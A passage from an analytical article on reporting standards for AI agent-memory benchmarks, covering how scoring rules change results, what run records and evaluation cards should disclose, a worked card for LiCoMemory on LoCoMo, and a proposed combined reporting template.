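The choice of rule therefore accounts for 2.3 of the 15.6 points. Agentless wins either way, and the first rule is better for judging a whole system, as it is for unanswered queries in a memory test. The second rule would be easier to defend if the testers' own computers had crashed. The number 50 isn't enough to tell whether that happened, but a record of each run's final status could be.

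A reader could do this whole calculation from a card that also listed how many problems each system solved and how many of its patches were missing. The example therefore supports a fuller card more than it supports publishing the records.

### Scoring the same runs again

Other cases do need the records. Masters and colleagues took saved results from six benchmarks and changed only the reporting rule.

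| Benchmark | Saved material | Rules compared | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | Generated code | Different scoring software | 0.6 |
| GPQA (science questions) | Model replies | Different ways to extract the answer | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Patches | Missing patches counted or left out | 2.3 of a 15.6-point gap |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Final answers | Fixed matching rules or an LLM judge | 4.2 |
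| τ-bench (customer service) | Tool calls | Final state of the database or the list of calls | 16.9 |
| MLE-bench (machine learning contests) | Contest entries | Above the median or gold medal only | 20.9 |

The largest effect comes from the choice of which achievement to count, and it is the least worrying. On MLE-bench, 34.2% of entries beat the median human competitor and 13.3% won gold. One line on a card saying which one was counted would be enough to keep a careful reader from confusing them.

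The τ-bench result is more serious because changing the grader reverses the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One grader checks whether the agent left the database in the right state. The others compare its tool calls with an expected list, so an agent that gets the right result with different calls can pass the first check and fail the others. A card could state which grader the team used, but readers would need the saved tool calls to discover that another grader reverses the ranking.

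BrowseComp is the closest to an ordinary memory test, in which an LLM judge marks short answers. Four graders disagreed on 274 of 5,064 answers, about 5%. Outsiders can repeat that check on a memory benchmark only if they have the graded answers.

These effect sizes are not typical, because Masters and colleagues could use only archives that at least two public rules could score. Their separate list of 37 conflicting reporting conventions is weaker evidence, because only five are labeled as comparing rules on the same output. One of those five is the gap between SWE-agent and Agentless, though their results come from different patches.

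For most memory evaluations, a published table with one row per run would support most outside checks. Each row needs the question number, the answer, the verdict, the number of memory calls, the tokens used and the final status. With the public questions and reference answers, outsiders could draw the whole Pass@B curve, separate wrong answers from late ones, compare two systems question by question and regrade every answer. They would need the full log only to trace where a fact was lost.

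### Storage and private conversations

Storage is a weak reason not to publish run records. Masters and colleagues' τ-bench release takes about 180 megabytes for 1,980 runs, so Shao and colleagues' 2,000 runs for one model, memory system and history size might need about as much space. Detailed logs can be far larger; MAESTRO's average 4 megabytes per run. Copying a million-token history into every memory record would add about 4 megabytes to each, but a record can point to the dataset version and session numbers instead. Paying people to write and maintain the export code probably costs more than storage.

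Privacy is a much better reason to withhold run records. A memory log may contain months of what someone told an assistant about their health, money and family. This concern applies when a company tests on real customers, but not when the tests use public datasets such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval.

Rollout cards allow redacted, restricted or summary-only releases, as long as the publisher lists what is missing and why. But redaction can remove what a reader wants to check. If Biscuit's owner were real and the company deleted every mention of the dog's food, no outsider could grade the answer again. The number of memory calls, the verdict and the final status reveal far less about the owner, so a company could usually release them for every run. Outsiders could then calculate Pass@B at any budget and the failure split, but they would still have to trust the company's judge.

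### A shared database of results

Even perfect records are hard to use if every team names its models, questions and metrics differently. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) addresses this with a public system that gathers results from leaderboards, developers and independent testers under one schema. The paper covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

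Each score gets an address with up to five levels: benchmark family, composite index, benchmark, subset and metric. These addresses would give LoCoMo's "open-domain" group of 841 questions a different label from the group of 96. The system then flags missing settings, measures how complete the benchmark's documentation is, identifies who reported the score, and checks for disagreements between reports. Nobody has to fill in another form, which is an advantage because checklists have historically had little uptake, as Reuel and colleagues note. A half-complete entry is still useful because readers can see what is missing.

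In the first results, 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one setting needed to repeat the test, most often the maximum output length or the temperature. All the agent results lack the field for limits, such as the number of steps allowed. When developers and outsiders reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied 0.0%.

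These figures measure what reached the database, not what the testers disclosed. AgentBench's paper gives its maximum number of turns, and Anthropic's system card gives effort levels and trials. When a field is missing exactly 100% of the time, the import software or the leaderboards it reads probably omit that field entirely. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to the public reporting record, but their own pipeline may cause some of them. Either way, readers of the database don't see the limits.

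For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and their results differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 94 of them. That threshold is not adjusted for sample size, so it would raise many false alarms on LoCoMo's smallest group.

For agent memory, the schema would also need to identify each result by the memory system and its version. It uses only the model, benchmark and metric, so results from Mem0 and Zep running on GPT-4o mini would look like two different scores for the same model.

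### One harness for everyone

Some of these problems would disappear if everyone ran the same test software. In Masters and colleagues' starkest example, the same language model, LLaMA-65B, scores 63.7 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with one set of evaluation code and 48.8 with another. With full disclosure, a reader would know that the prompts and answer extraction differed, but not how to convert one score into the other. Shared test software makes the conversion unnecessary, which is a strong argument for using it to rank memory systems.

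A common harness has two drawbacks. First, it has to set how an agent searches, which can favour one design. A limit of one search, for example, would suit HippoRAG and handicap LiCoMemory. Second, companies sell their models with their own harnesses. If a common harness replaced Codex's way of handling a full context window with its own, readers would learn little about what Codex users get.

Evaluation software can still have faults when everyone uses the same version. FastChat, the code behind the chat benchmark MT-Bench, drops an answer from the average when it can't read the judge's score. The rule is the same for every model, but a model whose answers confuse the judge more often has more of them dropped, and the published average doesn't show how many. Leaderboards should therefore use a common harness and still publish the number of dropped answers. Developers can report their own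 set-up as a second result, with the same card.

### Choosing which runs to publish

Masters and colleagues acknowledge that rollout cards do not prevent selective reporting. A team could run its memory system five times and publish a complete and accurate record of only the best run, and readers could not tell from that record that the run had been selected. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of five will typically be about 2.3 points above the average.

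The usual defence against selective reporting is to register a plan before the test, specifying the metric, the budget and the number of runs, and then publish every planned run. An outside tester can serve the same purpose if the developer has no say over which results appear. The Evaluation Cards schema has a field for a link to a registered plan, but its completion rate across the 635 benchmarks was 0.0%. Because the schema is new, this is weak evidence about how many plans exist, but readers of the database currently have no way to find one.

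## What does a filled-in card allow a reader to conclude?

A filled-in card supports narrow conclusions about one agent, one memory system and one set of questions, and its gaps show which wider conclusions are unsupported. LiCoMemory's results on LoCoMo are an example. Shao and colleagues ran this test to check their main LongMemEval results, with the same three Qwen3 agents, five history sizes and 282 questions at each size.

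The first eight rows below are the recommended fields. The other six cover details that have changed scores in other evaluations. "Derivable" means a reader can work out the entry from the published scores or released run tables.

| Row | Entry | In the paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and interface | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B, each searching LiCoMemory | Stated |
| Scale range | 0 to 400 irrelevant sessions | Stated |
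| Evidence condition | Evidence sessions fixed; source of the added sessions not given | Partly stated |
| Retrieval budget | Two memory calls, counted after the run; step limit on LoCoMo not given | Partly stated |
| Reliability (Pass@2), with 0 and then 400 irrelevant sessions | 8B: 7.1%, 5.7%; 32B: 58.5%, 57.4%; 235B: 69.5%, 66.3% | Stated |
| Interaction burden (P90R) | At least three calls for 8B with no irrelevant sessions | Derivable |
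| Failure regime | 8B with no irrelevant sessions: 91.84% of runs over budget | Stated |
| Breakdown onset, 70% target | 0 for all three agents | Derivable |
| Questions used | 282; selection not given | Partly stated |
| Judge | GPT-4o mini at temperature 0, instructions printed; no dated version | Partly stated |
| Repeated runs | One run per question at each history size | Stated |
| Token cost | Given for LongMemEval only | Missing |
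| Baselines | HippoRAG under the same conditions; no full-history or no-memory run | Partly stated |
| Crashed runs | No count and no scoring rule | Missing |

### The Qwen3-8B result

With no irrelevant sessions, Qwen3-8B answers 41.49% of the questions correctly but only 7.09% within two calls. The percentages convert to whole runs:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two calls or fewer | 20 | 3 |
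| More than two calls | 97 | 162 |

Almost all the runs that stopped in time were right, but they were probably on the easiest questions, so making the agent stop sooner might not help with the rest. Accepting late answers would help more, but would raise the score to at most 117 of 282 (41%), far below the 70% target.

The missing step limit makes the 259 over-budget runs harder to interpret, because the step limit greatly affected the share of this model's runs that went over budget on LongMemEval and might do the same on LoCoMo.

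Adding 400 irrelevant sessions lowers the number of right answers within two calls from 20 to 16, so the weakness was already there before they were added. The larger agents also lose little, from 165 to 162 with Qwen3-32B and from 196 to 187 with Qwen3-235B. The published intervals don't show whether a loss of nine questions is more than chance, but the released run tables contain the data needed for a paired comparison.

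### Which 282 questions?

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi use the term "silent subsetting" for testing on part of a benchmark without disclosing this or explaining how the part was chosen. Shao and colleagues disclose the number of items they used but don't explain how they chose them.

Category 1 in LoCoMo's data files has exactly 282 questions. Shao and colleagues' 282 questions are probably that group, since a random sample would more likely have been a round number, like their other samples (200, 500 and 2,000). Their run tables include a task identifier for every run, so anyone could check by matching the identifiers with LoCoMo's files.

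A category name alone would not identify the group of questions on a card, because researchers use the same names for different groups. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) calls LoCoMo's category 1 "multi-hop", meaning that the answer combines facts from several places. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) calls it "single-hop" and counts 281 questions in it. The likely cause, based on *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025), is that category 1 is multi-hop in LoCoMo's code but single-hop if one numbers the groups in the order the LoCoMo paper lists them.

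Reported scores imply two more versions of the category labels. *HyMem* (2026) reports an overall score of 89.55% for one run, which matches its category scores only if "single-hop" means the group of 282 questions and "temporal" the group of 841. *Goal-Oriented Reasoning for RAG-based Memory in Conversational Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) reports a "single-hop" score of 48.60% with a margin of error of 5.47 points. These figures fit 156 correct answers out of 321, the size of the group that others call temporal.

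| Source | Group of 282 | Group of 321 | Group of 96 | Group of 841 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* | multi-hop | temporal | open-domain | single-hop |
| *Compaction, decay and reinforcement* | single-hop | temporal | multi-hop | open-domain |
| *HyMem* | single-hop | multi-hop | open-domain | temporal |
| *Goal-Oriented Reasoning* | multi-hop | single-hop | temporal | open-domain |

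A card should therefore give the category number and the count.

If the 282 questions are category 1, the results probably understate how well the agents would do on LoCoMo as a whole. *MemStrata* (2026), a paper on another memory system, reports 56.4% on category 1, 88.0% on the group of 841 questions and 78.2% overall. HyMem also scores lower on category 1 (85.1%) than on the group of 841 (92.1%), averaged over three runs.

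A tight budget probably also hurts category 1 more than the largest group, which has 841 questions. A later MemStrata configuration raised the cap on retrieved text from 8,192 tokens to 24,000. Its accuracy was 16.3 points higher on category 1 and 1.9 points higher on the largest group, although the cap may not be the only change. In *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026), an agent averaged 3.16 turns on multi-hop questions and 2.07 on single-hop ones. If those labels follow LoCoMo's code, a limit of two calls would cut off many more runs in category 1 than in the largest group.

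Category 1 is also a weak test of a graph memory such as LiCoMemory, whose links should help most when a question mentions one thing and the answer depends on another it doesn't mention. *PRISM* (2026) examined 50 of the 282 questions and found only three of that kind. It estimates that there are about 17 in the whole category, with a 95% interval of 6 to 47. In 36 of the 50, the question's wording was enough to find the evidence.

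The selection also matters when comparing published scores. *LiCoMemory* (2025), the paper that introduced the system, reports 67.20% on LoCoMo with GPT-4o mini. Shao and colleagues report 67.0% for Qwen3-32B with 400 irrelevant sessions. The first score is an average of five runs on all 1,986 questions, including the adversarial ones, with the ordinary conversations as history. Because the model, questions and history all differ, the similar scores do not show that the result was replicated.

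### Where did the 400 sessions come from?

*LiCoMemory* reports that LoCoMo has ten conversations with an average of 27.2 sessions each, or 272 in total. At least 128 of the 400 sessions must therefore be repeats or come from somewhere else.

The session lengths suggest that the added sessions come from somewhere other than LoCoMo. A LoCoMo session averages about 590 tokens, so 400 of them would total roughly 235,000. Shao and colleagues list an average of 1.03 million tokens for 400 sessions, in a table that covers both LoCoMo and LongMemEval. Either that average describes only LongMemEval, or the added sessions are more than four times as long as LoCoMo's own.

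LongMemEval is the obvious source of padding, but its sessions are chats between a user and an assistant, while LoCoMo's are conversations between two named friends. A search for something one of the friends did could easily skip a chat about spreadsheet formulas. This might explain why HippoRAG loses only 0.7 to 2.8 points on LoCoMo, far less than on LongMemEval, though its lower starting scores on LoCoMo may also contribute. One line naming the source of the padding sessions would let readers judge whether the small losses reflect good memory or easy padding.

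### An onset of zero

With no irrelevant sessions added, the three agents score 7.1%, 58.5% and 69.5%. All three miss the 70% target, so they all have a breakdown onset of 0 despite their different scores.

Qwen3-235B answered 196 of the 282 questions correctly within two calls, two short of the 70% target. Its 95% interval is 5.3 points either way, so its true score could easily be above 70%. With two more correct answers at the start, its onset would have been somewhere from 100 to 400 instead of 0.

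A difference of two questions is smaller than several known sources of error. In three runs on a group of the same size, HyMem got 240, 243 and 237 questions right. If the errors that penfieldlabs found in LoCoMo's answer key are spread evenly, about 18 of the 282 questions have a faulty reference answer. A lenient judge can also mark wrong answers as correct.

The word "breakdown" is also misleading. LiCoMemory with Qwen3-235B loses only 3.2 points on LoCoMo but gets the worst possible onset, and it gets the best possible onset after a similarly small loss on LongMemEval, where it starts from a higher score. When a system misses the target at the smallest size, evaluators should report its score and write "below target from the start" instead of 0.

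### Three claims the card supports, and three it doesn't

The card supports these claims:

- On these questions, LiCoMemory with Qwen3-8B rarely gives a right answer within two calls, even when the store holds only the evidence sessions. The top of the 95% interval is about 10%.
- Accepting that agent's late answers would not bring it near 70%, because most of its late answers are wrong.
- The choice of agent matters far more here than the added sessions. Replacing Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-235B raises Pass@2 by 62 points, while adding 400 sessions lowers it by at most 3.2.

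It doesn't support these:

- One memory design is better than another. With no irrelevant sessions, HippoRAG leads LiCoMemory by 51 points with Qwen3-8B and by 2.8 with Qwen3-32B, but trails by 5.3 with Qwen3-235B. These are also single implementations, and Shao and colleagues themselves rule out a universal ranking of designs.
- LiCoMemory copes with years of conversation between the same two people. The added sessions may have been easy to ignore, and no fact changed as the history grew.
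- LiCoMemory is worth using on LoCoMo. The original conversations are short enough for a modern model to read in full, and the card has no run in which the agents did so.

A run with the evidence placed in the prompt would also help show whether Qwen3-8B's poor result comes from searching or reading. He et al. publish reference scores for runs with no history, the full history and only the evidence, alongside the scores for their memory systems.

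### A combined template

Most of the rows below come from three published proposals: the eight fields from Shao and colleagues, the disclosure fields from Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, and the rollout cards from Masters and colleagues. "Synthesis" marks additions that none of the three sets out in this form. These additions follow from experiments in which an omitted detail changed a score or its meaning.

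Every report of an agent-memory score needs these rows:

| Row | What to write | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| System | Answering model, memory system and version, model that writes the memory | Shao and colleagues; version and writing model are synthesis |
| Questions | Dataset version, category numbers, count in each, how chosen | Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi; category numbers are synthesis |
| Evidence condition | Relevant, irrelevant, outdated and conflicting material within reach, and its source | Shao and colleagues; source is synthesis |
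| Budget | Memory calls allowed; enforced or counted afterwards; whether the agent knew; tokens returned | Shao and colleagues; all but the number of calls is synthesis |
| Harness | Software version, prompts, tools, step limit, sampling settings, run date | Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi |
| Judge | Dated version, instructions, error rate on known right and wrong answers | Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi; instructions and error rate are synthesis |
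| Score | Accuracy and Pass@B, each with a 95% interval | Shao and colleagues; accuracy alongside is synthesis |
| Failures | Right and wrong answers, within and over budget | Shao and colleagues; four-way split is synthesis |
| Run accounting | Runs started, answered, refused, crashed and stopped by a limit, and how each counts | Masters and colleagues; refusals and limits are synthesis |
| Repeated runs | Number of runs, each score, whether the memory was rebuilt | Synthesis |
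| Baselines | Same model with the full history, and with none | Synthesis |
| Run table | Question, answer, verdict, calls, tokens and status for each run | Shortened from Masters and colleagues |

Other rows are needed only for particular claims:

| Claim about | What to add | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Smallest and largest history, in sessions and tokens; Pass@B at every size tested | Shao and colleagues; tokens and every size are synthesis |
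| Scale | P90R, and the largest number of calls in any run | Shao and colleagues; largest number is synthesis |
| Scale | Breakdown onset, with a target fixed in advance | Shao and colleagues; fixing it in advance is synthesis |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time, and money at a stated price | Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi |
| Cost | Separate totals for building the memory and answering | Synthesis |
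| Changing facts | Number of questions with an outdated, conflicting or repeated version of the fact within reach | Synthesis |
| Changing facts | How often the search returned both old and current versions, and how often the agent used the old one | Synthesis |

*DolphinBench* is stricter about cost and requires total cost and median task time with every result, whatever the claim. That is sensible for a public leaderboard, where readers are choosing a product, but a researcher who claims only that a model misreads outdated facts can leave out the cost rows.

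The rows on changing facts need a separate entry for each kind of change. Shao and colleagues distinguish five ways to alter a history: adding irrelevant sessions, repeating the evidence, leaving in outdated evidence, adding conflicting evidence, and changing the user's preferences. They tested only the first. Each alteration gives the agent a different task, so a system that handles an updated dog-food ration may still fail when the vet and the kennel give different figures.

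A row can be short. *MemStrata* reports crashed runs in its results table with "1,205/1,540" and "4 failure zeros", so a reader can see that those four runs count as wrong and could change the score by at most 0.26 points. A team with no figure for a row should keep the row and write "not recorded". If the LoCoMo card omitted its baselines row, a reader could easily miss that none of the agents had read the full conversation.
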